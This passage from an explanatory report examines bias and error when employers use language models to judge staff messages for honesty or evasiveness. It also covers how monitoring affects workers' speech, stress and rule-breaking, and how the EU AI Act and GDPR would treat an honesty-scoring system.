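Models that look for evasiveness could also wrongly flag second-language writers. *Style over Substance?* (2026) cites research showing that native and second-language writers differ in how precisely they express certainty and doubt. Ma and colleagues' model often mistook a direct answer for a partly evasive one because the speaker had hedged. Someone who writes "maybe I can finish Thursday" because they don't know how to say "I expect to finish on Thursday" could be misjudged in the same way. This is a guess, because no published test seems to compare how often native and second-language writers are flagged as evasive.

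### Autistic and other neurodivergent employees

Many autistic people prefer to communicate directly and literally, according to *NeuroBridge* (2025), and others sometimes mistake this for rudeness. If a manager writes, "Can you send me the file?", an autistic employee might reply "Yes" and wait for the actual request. A model without much context could read that as obstruction.

People also wrongly suspect autistic adults of lying. Lim, Young and Brewer (2021), in *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, filmed interviews in which 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults truthfully denied taking $20 from an envelope. Viewers rated the autistic adults 0.86 points more deceptive on a scale from 2 to 12. After the researchers asked viewers to suppose the person was autistic, the gap shrank to 0.20 and was no longer statistically significant. An earlier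 study found no gap in credibility when autistic witnesses described a simulated first-aid incident. That study is less like an employer's investigation than the interviews about the money are, because its witnesses had no obvious reason to lie.

The suspicion that autistic people are more inclined to lie seems unjustified. *Autistic adults’ inclination to lie in everyday situations* found no significant difference between autistic and non-autistic adults in how inclined they said they were to lie.

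Lim and colleagues used video, so eye contact and facial expressions may have affected the ratings. But judgments based on text could also disadvantage autistic people. *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview* notes that, in some studies, autistic adults gave less detailed accounts of events than non-autistic adults. Markowitz and Levine's prompt about checkable details led models to call most honest statements lies. Nobody seems to have tested whether that prompt produces even more false accusations against autistic people.

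The closest test using written text concerns a different accusation, that the writer used AI. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. With every post cut to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is worth taking seriously, although the detector is out of date and some posters were probably in the wrong group.

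*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) asked six models whether a user should correct a colleague's small mistake in a meeting. Only one model gave significantly different advice when the user disclosed that they were autistic. This is somewhat reassuring, but giving someone advice is very different from judging their emails, so the result doesn't settle whether models wrongly flag some groups more often.

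Evidence on other conditions is even more limited. Orita and colleagues cite research in which spelling and grammatical errors made people judge an email's sender as less intelligent, less conscientious and less trustworthy. This could hurt employees with dyslexia if models react the same way.

### Assertive women

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people penalise women more than men for the same assertive behaviour. A model could learn this bias from its training data and judge "I need this by noon, and I don't want to ask again" more harshly from Emma than from James. An employer could test for this by swapping the names, but there seems to be no published test of this kind on workplace messages.

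*Unequal Verdicts* (2026) had language models label statements true or false and changed only the speaker's gender. The change reversed some labels, but the average disparities between men and women were modest. Models sometimes change their verdicts when they judge the same text twice, so a few reversals don't prove bias. Another limitation is that the task was fake news detection, which relies more on general knowledge than on the speaker's tone.

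### Honesty across languages and cultures

Some supposed signs of lying depend on culture. In some studies, liars from individualist cultures such as the United States used "I" less often, apparently to distance themselves from the lie, while liars from collectivist cultures used it more often or showed no difference. A model that applied the American pattern everywhere would wrongly flag many honest people as liars.

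*Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures* (Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis, 2025) tested small open models on honest and deceptive writing in five languages and six cultural settings, with Spain and Mexico counted separately. The texts included product reviews and opinions on subjects such as friendship. Models trained on English examples did best, but their advantage was smaller in most other languages. A model adapted for Romanian was right only 50.2% of the time when given no examples, no better than guessing.

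The researchers also had a model write honest and deceptive texts while impersonating people from each country. It used much the same signs of deception for every country, which suggests that it hadn't learned how lying differs between cultures or wasn't applying what it had learned. The largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters, so a stronger one might do better.

Papantoniou and colleagues measured accuracy for each language but didn't report how often the models called honest people liars. A model could be equally accurate in two languages and still accuse far more honest people in one of them. No published test seems to compare how often language models falsely accuse people of lying across groups defined by race, first language or disability.

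Researchers could look for such differences in an existing collection of 320 videos of 80 people, described in *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023). Miah and colleagues took the opinions about friends on which they tested GPT-4o from this collection. Its creators intended it partly for research on race and gender in lie detection, but only about 160 of the statements are honest. If half of those came from each of two groups, and a model wrongly called about 40% of one group's honest statements lies, the test would reliably detect a difference only if the other group's rate was at least roughly 22 percentage points higher.

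### How a small gap grows

A much smaller gap could still greatly affect who gets investigated. Suppose innocent employees in two groups each send 5,000 messages, and the model wrongly flags 1% of messages from the first group and 2% from the second. Employees would average 50 flags in the first group and 100 in the second. If the company investigates anyone with more than 75 flags, an employee with the average number for their group would be investigated only in the second group.

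| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate per message | 1% | 2% |
| Average false flags per person | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of more than 75 flags | About 1 in 3,000 | More than 99% |
| Innocent people investigated out of 1,000 | Probably none | About 995 |

If the errors are independent, most people's totals fall within about 20 of their group's average, so a threshold of 75 separates the groups almost perfectly. The company would then be investigating people for how they write, even though it applied the same rule to everyone.

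Real groups are more varied. If the false-positive rate were 1% for half of the second group and 3% for the other half, the average would still be 2%, but the company would investigate about half of the group instead of nearly all of it. That would still be seriously unjust to the people whose style the model misreads.

### What might reduce the bias

An overall error rate can hide a gap between groups. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages from one group and 2% from another. If the second group makes up a tenth of the workforce and everyone sends the same number of harmless messages, the overall false-positive rate is 1.1%, which looks fine. Vendors should report errors separately for each group. To distinguish 1% from 2% with reasonable confidence, they would need to test about 2,300 harmless messages from each group, and more if many came from the same few people.

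These reports should also include abuse that the model misses, because false flags alone can make a model look almost fair. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) tested how well models find text biased against various groups. For Llama Guard 3 8B, a model built to screen harmful text, the disparity between targeted groups was 0.046 for false flags and 0.510 for missed cases, where 0 means equal treatment.

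Few employers know which dialect each employee speaks, and many employees would object to being asked. Employers can instead test the model by having people rewrite harmless messages in another dialect or in typical second-language phrasing. If the model flags more of the rewritten versions than of the originals, it's reacting to the style.

Removing names can help with bias that the names cause. In *Veracity Bias and Beyond* (2025), models judged identical solutions differently depending on the author's apparent race, including when only a name suggested it. But the Japanese study gave the raters no names, and the models still marked the learners down. An employer could also have one model rewrite every message in standard language before another model judges it. That might remove the dialect, but it could also remove a real insult or make a polite message sound cold.

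Rewriting the prompt to ask for fairness has had mixed results. It reduced dialect bias in many of Kondapally and colleagues' tests, but the effect depended on the exact wording and varied between runs. Junias (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, found that a prompt with ethical guidance reduced gender bias when it also included one worked example, but racial disparities persisted. That study tested identifying depression from interviews, so the result may not apply to judging conduct at work.

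Telling a model that a writer uses a dialect generally increased bias in the German study, and it also increased bias in Kondapally and colleagues' side-by-side comparisons. By contrast, similar information made human labellers less likely to call tweets offensive. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that a note saying "this employee is autistic" would make a model more lenient.

Retraining doesn't reliably solve the problem. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the average gap on about half of the traits, but the gaps for rudeness and aggression grew when the model rated tweets one at a time. An employer that used the retrained model this way to find rude messages would get a larger gap than with the original model.

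Changing a single threshold for everyone doesn't remove the gap either. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model wrongly flagged more African American English than standard English at every threshold. Separate thresholds for each group could equalise the false flags. In the example above, the second group would need a threshold of about 135 flags to get the same protection as the first. But the employer would then investigate someone in the first group after about 26 correct flags on top of the usual false ones, and someone in the second group only after about 36. The employer would also have to sort its staff into groups, which raises problems under discrimination law.

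A more promising approach is to ask questions that leave less room for interpretation. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 19,800 answers from 11 models about how urgently police should respond to various calls. Bias related to religious appearance, gender and race emerged when the seriousness of an incident was unclear, but largely disappeared when the details of the call made it clear. It is usually much easier to tell whether a message contains a threat, or whether a test log lists twelve units, than whether someone has a bad attitude. Employers could reasonably expect less bias if they limited models to the clearer questions, though nobody seems to have tested this on staff messages.

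### Are human managers any fairer?

Human managers are biased too. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Black speaker gave an alibi, and people found him less trustworthy when he used African American English. If a model is less biased than the manager it replaces, employees could be better off with the model.

The Japanese study is the best direct comparison, and it partly supports this argument. The gaps in the models' ratings were generally smaller than those in people's ratings, especially on the scale that included trustworthiness. But people marked down all the learners about equally, while the models' ratings also varied with the learners' first language. Neither people nor models were fair, and a test of six models on student emails can't show which would be fairer in a particular company.

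A model's bias can also spread further than a manager's. An employee with a prejudiced manager may be able to move to another team or appeal to someone who sees things differently. If the company runs one model on everyone's messages, the employee faces the same bias on every team.

It's much easier to test a model for bias than a manager. An employer can submit the same thousand messages twice, changing only the names or the dialect, and count how many verdicts change. A manager would notice the repetition and might answer more carefully the second time.

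## How do employees react when a model reads their messages?

Employees who know that a language model will read their messages may word them differently, phone instead or say nothing. Tests of a model's accuracy don't measure this change because they use messages that people have already written. No published study seems to have measured it either, so most of the evidence comes from research on other kinds of electronic monitoring at work. That research dates back to the 1980s and mostly covers the tracking of phone calls, keystrokes or output.

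### How a chilling effect works

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech because they expect someone to watch or punish it. Suppose a billing clerk is thinking of sending a colleague this message:

> Does this look right to you? I think we've been charging these people twice.

The clerk would like the company to fix the problem but is afraid of getting into trouble for raising it. Let *b* be how much the clerk values speaking up, *c* the cost of a penalty, and *p* the clerk's own estimate of the chance of one. The message is worth sending only if

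p × c < b

If the clerk sees a penalty as 100 times as bad as speaking up is good, they will send the message only if they think the chance of a penalty is below 1%. Even if the real chance is 0.1%, a clerk who guesses 3% will say nothing, and the customers will keep paying twice.

The clerk is more likely to guess that the risk of being flagged is high when the rule is unclear. A rule against threats or slurs shouldn't deter the clerk, who can see that the message contains neither. But if the model flags "disloyalty" or "a negative attitude", no criticism is clearly safe. A colleague who takes the question badly will probably say so, and the clerk can explain, whereas the clerk may learn of a flag months later or never. If the penalty could be dismissal, even a small risk may be enough to stop the clerk from sending the message.

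By this reasoning, people would say less when a model judges their character than when it checks for a short, published list of forbidden conduct, but nobody seems to have tested this on employees.

There is evidence that people react to being watched. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013, even though reading the articles was legal.

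### Which messages people are likeliest to hold back

Employees will go on sending routine messages such as "The meeting has moved to three" because these carry no risk. They have more reason to hold back messages that could get them into trouble and mostly benefit someone else. For example, a clerk who speaks up so that customers get their money back takes a personal risk for the customers' benefit.

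Complaints, dissent, reports of wrongdoing, union organising and requests for help are exposed in this way, and a model could easily misjudge them. A harassment complaint may quote the harasser's words. Someone who suspects fraud may ask a colleague to keep quiet until they are sure, which could look like the "secrecy" that Smarsh's agent is meant to find. Union organisers criticise the employer and often have good reason not to do so openly. An employee who asks for help may have to admit to being behind with work or unable to cope, and may worry about who will read that when the next redundancies are decided. US law protects some of this speech, but a worried employee may not know that or want to rely on it.

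An employer could therefore lose much of the information it most needs while the number of messages barely changes.

The AI Now Institute's *Your Boss's AI May Already Be Reading Your Slack Messages* quotes the institute's executive director, Amba Kak, as saying that message monitoring has "a chilling effect on what people are saying in the workplace". It also cites a 2023 survey in which more than 56% of employees said that being watched made them anxious and 43% called it a violation of trust. Kak's opinion and the employees' descriptions of their feelings don't measure how many complaints went unwritten, which is hard to count.

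### What monitoring does to stress and performance

In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 separate samples from 63 studies of electronic monitoring. The table gives their results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | How researchers usually measured it | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring (95% confidence interval) |
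|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | Workers' own ratings | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Stress | Mostly workers' own ratings | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Performance | Mostly output recorded in experiments | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Rule-breaking and other harmful conduct | Reports by workers or their colleagues | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

The effects on stress and satisfaction are real but small. If half of a workforce were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of the monitored employees had above-average stress, compared with 46% of the others. The results varied a lot between studies. If the true effects follow a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with lower stress in roughly a quarter of settings.

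The average may understate the stress in real jobs. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in field studies but zero in laboratory studies, perhaps because participants who sort pegs for five minutes have little to fear from the result. But most field studies compared people who were already working with or without monitoring. Employers may monitor stressful jobs more, and many of these studies took place in call centres.

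The finding on performance is more awkward for employers, since performance is a common reason to monitor people. In a separate 2022 meta-analysis of more than 23,000 people, Daniel Ravid of the University of New Mexico also found no correlation between monitoring and performance, Scientific American reported. Cornelius König, who worked on both the Siegel meta-analysis and a later review of the field, thinks workers may briefly try harder but then get used to being watched.

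Some studies find that monitoring has benefits. In a 2024 study on the freelancing site Upwork, top performers who were allowed to turn off the monitoring software without being told why became nearly 20% less productive. Productivity didn't fall among those who were told they had earned the privilege by working well. A 2020 study found that electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed their legal hours but more likely to crash. An employer that counts rude messages could have a similar problem if the count falls because a bully has started being rude in person instead.

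### Why monitored workers may break more rules

The small positive correlation between monitoring and rule-breaking could mean that employers monitor people who already misbehave. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment to test whether monitoring itself can cause rule-breaking.

In a survey of more than 100 US employees, monitored workers reported more unapproved breaks, theft of office equipment and deliberately slow work. The researchers then gave another 200 employees a series of tasks with an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance. The employees who were told this cheated more than the others.

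Thiel and colleagues argue that monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their own conduct. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for what they did. Someone who would normally think "I shouldn't do this" may instead think that catching misconduct is the employer's job. The effect was weaker when the researchers treated participants respectfully and paid them the reward they had promised.

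*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, a field experiment, offers a different explanation. Monitoring made workers substantially less punctual, and it improved the quality of their work only when the incentives were harsh. It had no effect on theft, and about 10% of participants stole something. The workers seemed to be retaliating against an employer that distrusted them. Both explanations are plausible, and both suggest that an employer that monitors people should treat them fairly.

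Neither experiment shows that monitoring always backfires. Thiel and colleagues acknowledge that it has reduced theft by restaurant workers, and they think it can work when a specific offence brings an immediate response. A filter that detects slurs and soon leads to a conversation with the sender at least partly fits that description. Employees can't tell what would raise or lower an honesty score, so it doesn't fit, and they may well take it as a sign of distrust.

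### Is a machine easier to accept than a manager?

People sometimes prefer to have a machine watch them. In all five experiments in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021), participants were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than by people. They worried less about negative judgments when they believed no human was involved.

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found the opposite in four experiments. In two of them, people worked on ideas for a theme park over Zoom while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them and sent messages evaluating their work. The messages were much the same in both cases.

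In the first Zoom experiment, with 157 people, 30.9% of those monitored by an AI criticised the monitoring when invited to give feedback, compared with 6.6% of those monitored by a person. The AI group also came up with 27% fewer ideas when working alone (an average of 6.07, against 8.37). The research assistant had spoken to participants and then left, while the AI feed had stayed on screen. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the monitor, whether human or AI, present throughout and sending written messages. The AI group still produced 20% fewer ideas. These results are more informative than a survey because they measure what people did. But everyone was monitored, so it is unclear whether the AI reduced people's output or the human increased it.

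The other two experiments relied on people's own reports. In one, participants remembered having less autonomy under an algorithm than under a person, and a greater desire to criticise, avoid or game the monitoring. In the other, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales while an algorithm or a person analysed their calls. They felt that they had less autonomy under the algorithm when the purpose was to evaluate them, but not when it was to help them improve. They were also less inclined to quit when the purpose was to help them improve, whether an algorithm or a person did the monitoring.

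People may mainly dislike being judged, which would help reconcile the two sets of findings. Raveendhran and Fast's participants expected less judgment from a machine, but the machine in Schlund and Zitek's study gave people feedback on their performance. Who sees the results also matters. *Article published* (2025), a notice from the German university FAU, describes a scenario study of 886 people in which participants felt more anxious about evaluation and were less accepting of monitoring when managers had access to the data.

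A model that flags messages for human resources combines what people disliked in both cases, because a machine makes the judgment and a person then sees it. The model may also judge a sentence without the context that would excuse it. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue that this loss of context is an overlooked reason people resist algorithmic surveillance. They surveyed 435 European online crowdworkers in three rounds, but these workers have little in common with office staff writing to colleagues they know.

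### What people hold back once they know about AI

The closest recent evidence concerns people who learn that AI could be trained on their work. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) randomly assigned 1,039 employed Americans to watch one of two videos about what AI can do in the workplace. Only one video explained that developers can train such systems on employee surveillance data.

People who watched that video said they would be less willing to document their work and more likely to evade monitoring. Among participants who had useful work information in personal email, unofficial chats or their own AI prompts, those who had watched the video reported being about 6% less willing to share any of it with their employer.

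A later version of the study offered its 971 participants a real $10 bonus for letting AI train on their survey answers. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that 41% of the informed group turned it down, compared with 25% of the other group. Quite a few people will evidently give up money to keep their data from AI, but these participants had reason to fear that it would learn to replace them, not that it would call them dishonest. They were also dealing with a survey company rather than their boss.

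### How staff adapt, and what that does to the data

The simplest response is to talk somewhere else, such as on a personal phone or in the car park. As in the earlier example, if 1% of messages are abusive and a model catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, about 14% of its flags are correct. Now suppose the employees with the most to hide are more likely to switch to personal phones, so that half of the abusive messages move there but only a tenth of the harmless ones. Even if its error rates on the remaining messages stay the same, the model will catch only 40% of all the abusive messages, and about 8% of its flags will be correct.

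When employees move conversations to private channels, the company also loses records that could clear someone. If a colleague told an engineer by text that the safety tests were finished, the company's email won't contain that message. Treating the move itself as suspicious would put innocent employees at further risk, because someone may only want to discuss a medical appointment in private.

UC Today reports that some companies, such as Zapier, encourage staff to use public Slack channels by default because most AI tools can't see the private ones. This would give the tools more to read, but employees probably won't post complaints about a manager in public.

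Others will stay on the company's systems and write blandly. "This plan is a mistake and I've said so twice" becomes "Happy to discuss further". A miserable team may then have the same mood score as a contented one. If an employer announces monitoring in March and negative messages fall in April, it can't tell from the software whether people are happier or more careful. Employees who still write bluntly could also stand out more, particularly in a system that learns what is normal at each company.

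People have even more reason to adapt when a score affects their pay or rating. Green cites Amazon workers who gamed a leaderboard of AI use. An employee whose rating depends on positive language can easily add "Great point!" to every reply, which makes the number of compliments a poor measure of goodwill.

Many employees already use a chatbot to improve their messages. Canadian HR Reporter's *'We're becoming statistically boring'* describes a June 2026 survey of 921 US workers by the website Omni Calculator, in which 38% used AI to answer awkward or difficult messages and 37% to soften or rephrase their tone. A quarter of those who used AI for workplace messages said their writing no longer sounded like them. Workers may have had many reasons to use AI besides monitoring, so the survey doesn't show that they did it because they feared being read. A model that checks these messages for signs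 of the writer's attitude would be judging sentences that another model wrote.

A chatbot may spare a second-language writer a false flag by correcting grammar that would have made them seem less competent. But it can also weaken a serious message. "We are overcharging these customers" might come back as "It may be worth reviewing our billing approach", which would hide from both the model and the manager how worried the clerk was. The News International's *Study reveals AI can silence employees, not just help them* (2026) questions whether a complaint smoothed by a chatbot still counts as speaking up. Organisational psychologists define employee voice as a readiness to speak when silence would be safer, and better wording doesn't remove the risk of speaking.

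People who try to evade a classifier can sometimes succeed, and those who intend harm have the strongest reason to try. An employer's system may therefore end up reading mostly messages from honest people who are careful about what they write and from guilty people who are careless.

### When staff accept monitoring

Many employees don't object to an employer analysing their messages if they have a choice and the reason is good. In a survey by the software company Qualtrics, 43% said they would probably or definitely volunteer their work messages and emails to help find and fix problems with their experience at work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). The question didn't cover using the messages to discipline anyone.

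Employees seem to react better to monitoring when employers are open about it and limit its scope. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of Ravid's meta-analysis, found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70%. They recommend giving staff a say in what is off limits and access to their own data. They also mention Symphony, a messaging platform for financial firms, which lets managers monitor conversations only as far as record-keeping and legal compliance require.

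Few employers seem to be this open. In a 2026 poll by the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, 7% of workers said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitors them, while 70% said it had not. Some of the 70% may work for employers that don't use AI monitoring, so the poll doesn't show how many employers are hiding it. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which 90% of the US firms that collected data through surveillance said workers couldn't opt out.

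The evidence is mixed on whether using the data to support employees also helps. Schlund and Zitek's participants preferred monitoring used for coaching, but they were responding to an imagined job. In Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis, monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress when workers received feedback and almost none when they didn't. Satisfaction was also lower with feedback. Performance feedback may feel like criticism even when the employer calls it coaching, and there were too few studies of truly developmental monitoring to tell whether it is better. Burger King and Co-op Legal Services describe their systems as coaching tools, but staff may still wonder what happens to someone who keeps scoring badly.

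Monitoring might even make some people speak more freely. An employee who has seen the company stop a bully after a model found the messages may be more willing to report the next bully. In an April 2026 Harris Poll of more than 1,300 US workers, cited by Dunham, six in ten said they had a toxic boss, so many people could benefit. Robert Hurley of Fordham University told Dunham that employees who already trust their employer may believe the monitoring is for their benefit. But staff probably lack that trust at the companies where they most need protection from their managers.

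Nobody seems to have measured whether having a model read their messages makes employees more willing to report abuse. An employer could test this by introducing the tool in randomly chosen departments first. Counting complaints wouldn't be enough, since a rise could mean more abuse or more willingness to report it. The employer would also have to survey staff anonymously in every department, asking whether they had experienced abuse and whether they had told anyone.

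## What do European and British law allow?

Suppose a company with offices in Dublin, Munich and Manchester runs a language model over all its staff chat. Each month the model gives every employee an honesty score from 0 to 100, based only on the wording of their messages, and human resources investigates anyone who scores below 40. No EU or British statute deals specifically with honesty scores, so the system's legality depends on general rules about AI, personal data, privacy and employment. In the EU, the company would probably break data protection law, but probably not the ban on emotion recognition at work.

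### The ban on emotion recognition

The EU's main law on AI is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It prohibits nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. One of these eight, Article 5(1)(f), forbids using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer that breaks this ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

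Article 5(1)(f) doesn't specify what kind of data the system uses, but the Act elsewhere defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, which means data about someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines apply the same limit to the ban. The ban therefore covers a system that infers anger from an employee's voice, face or typing rhythm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that it doesn't cover one that infers anger from written text. The ban probably doesn't cover a model that works only from the transcript of a phone call either.

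The ban might not cover detecting dishonesty even if the company used biometric data. The Act's examples of emotions include anger, shame and contempt. Lying is closer to an intention, and lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the definition of emotion recognition includes "emotions or intentions" but the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission's guidelines don't explain the difference. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* argues for a broad reading that would cover systems claimed to detect a worker's intentions from biometric data.

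The guidelines give some support to the broad reading. They treat "attitude" as equivalent to emotion, so a vendor can't avoid the ban by relabelling an emotion as an attitude. One of their examples is a system that infers that a student is "furious and about to become violent". A lie detector that detects fear in someone's voice would probably be illegal on either reading, because it infers an emotion in order to judge honesty.

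The company's chat scores use no biometric data, so this dispute doesn't affect them. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban more widely. Until it does, an employer can reasonably rely on the guidelines' exclusion of text.

### Is an honesty score a social score?

Article 5(1)(c) bans some systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personality characteristics, including inferred ones. A monthly honesty score drawn from staff chat fits this part of the definition well. The article applies to private companies as well as governments.

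However, the ban applies only if the score leads to one of two kinds of unfavourable treatment. The first is treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. Passing the company's scores to a landlord would probably qualify. Using work messages to make decisions about work probably wouldn't, although this is less clear for a personal message, such as one to a friend at work about a divorce.

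The other kind is treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. Suppose the company dismisses someone for scoring 35, with no other evidence. The employee could argue that the dismissal was unjustified because the score doesn't show that they lied. They could also point out that prompted models were right only about 55% of the time in the largest published test. This is a serious argument, but no court seems to have ruled on it. The employer would reply that the Act's preamble protects lawful evaluations carried out for a specific purpose. If a low score led only to a conversation with HR, the employee's case would be much weaker.

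### The high-risk category

The Act allows "high-risk" systems but attaches duties to them, and the honesty scores fit this category much better. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, treats either monitoring or evaluating as enough. It defines behaviour to include how people interact with colleagues and whether they follow, or are likely to follow, workplace rules. It gives employee risk profiling as an example, and an honesty score is hard to distinguish from that.

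The company can't avoid the category by having HR review the scores, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. The provider of a listed system can sometimes claim an exemption, for instance if the system performs only a narrow procedural task. But the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that systems that profile people never qualify, and profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's reliability or behaviour.

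Small changes to a system can put it in a different category. The table applies the 2025 guidelines and the 2026 draft to six examples.

| What the system does | Does the emotion ban cover it? | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the wording of staff chat for honesty | No | Yes |
| Infers agents' anger from their voices on calls | Yes | The ban already applies |
| Infers frustration from typing rhythm | Yes | The ban already applies |
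| Scores agents' empathy from call transcripts | Probably not | Yes |
| Warns only the writer that a message may sound rude | No | Probably not |
| Searches traders' messages solely to meet a legal duty | No | Probably not |

The draft also excludes systems that an employer uses purely to protect property and company assets. This could become a large loophole, because a vendor might describe the same honesty score as "insider threat protection" and say it exists only to prevent theft. The exclusion should end once the company uses the score in appraisals, but the draft doesn't make clear whether disciplining a suspected thief would also end it. The 2025 guidelines on emotion recognition are stricter, since they don't accept property protection or fraud prevention as a safety reason.

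Whether a chatbot is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intended, so a general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone could use it to judge staff. But if an employer gives the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose, Article 25 of the EU AI Act makes the employer the provider, whatever the chatbot's terms of use allow. A manager who adds a sentence about honesty to a prompt could therefore make the company responsible for the risk management, technical documentation and testing that a software developer would normally handle.

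### What the high-risk rules would require

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it, and to state its accuracy in the instructions. The accuracy must be "appropriate", but the Act sets no minimum. A vendor could therefore disclose that its honesty model is right 60% of the time and argue that this is appropriate for deciding which messages a person reads first.

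The employer must tell workers and their representatives about the system before using it. It must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that helps these people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an employer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision seriously affects them. The employer has to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Telling an employee that their messages scored 35 out of 100 would hardly be enough. A better explanation would identify the statements the company believes were false and the records that contradict them, but a company with those records could have made its decision without the score.

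### The delay to December 2027

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was signed on 8 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release gives the final vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

The delay came partly because the technical standards companies could use to show compliance weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The bodies had published one of the standards by then. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they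 mostly postpone its requirements.

Employees probably can't use the right to an explanation before December 2027. The Omnibus doesn't postpone that right, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until then.

If a private employer has a system in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The honesty scorer could therefore stay outside these rules for years if the company introduces it before then. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. It's unclear whether switching to a new model or rewriting the prompt would count as a significant design change. It probably should, because even a small change to a prompt can greatly alter how many people a model classifies as dishonest.

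### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, has no exception for text. The messages are personal data, and so is the score, because it is a judgment about an identifiable person. The company therefore needs a lawful basis for producing the score.

Consent is a poor legal basis for honesty scoring, because European data protection authorities consider that employees can rarely consent freely. An employee whose manager asks them to agree may reasonably worry about how a refusal will look. A company would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests". It would then have to identify a genuine interest, show that the scoring is necessary for it, and show that the employees' rights don't outweigh it.

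Preventing fraud is a legitimate interest, but it is much harder to show that scoring employees' messages is necessary for that purpose. A company worried about false expense claims can check them against receipts, which is less intrusive and more reliable than scoring everyone's chat. A model that does little better than guessing barely helps to prevent fraud. The company would also be analysing the messages of hundreds of people it has no reason to suspect. Some of those messages will mention an illness or a union meeting, and Article 9 of the GDPR requires a further justification for processing that kind of information. Employees can also use the GDPR to get a copy of their data and challenge anything inaccurate, though it is difficult to prove that an honesty score of 35 should have been 70.

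Before it starts, the company would almost certainly have to do a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to employees and how it will reduce them. EU regulators use nine criteria to decide when an assessment is needed, and usually expect one for a project that meets two. The honesty scorer meets at least four, because it scores people, monitors them systematically, uses new technology, and affects people who can't easily object. If the assessment finds a high risk that the company can't reduce, it has to consult the regulator before going ahead.

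Article 22 restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone and are based solely on automated processing. Automatic dismissal for a low score would clearly be such a decision. Article 22 can also apply when HR makes the final choice. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, a German credit agency calculated the probability that people would repay a loan, and lenders decided whether to lend. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to an HR department that upheld nearly every low score without checking anything else. Article 22 is less likely to apply if the score only leads to a proper investigation.

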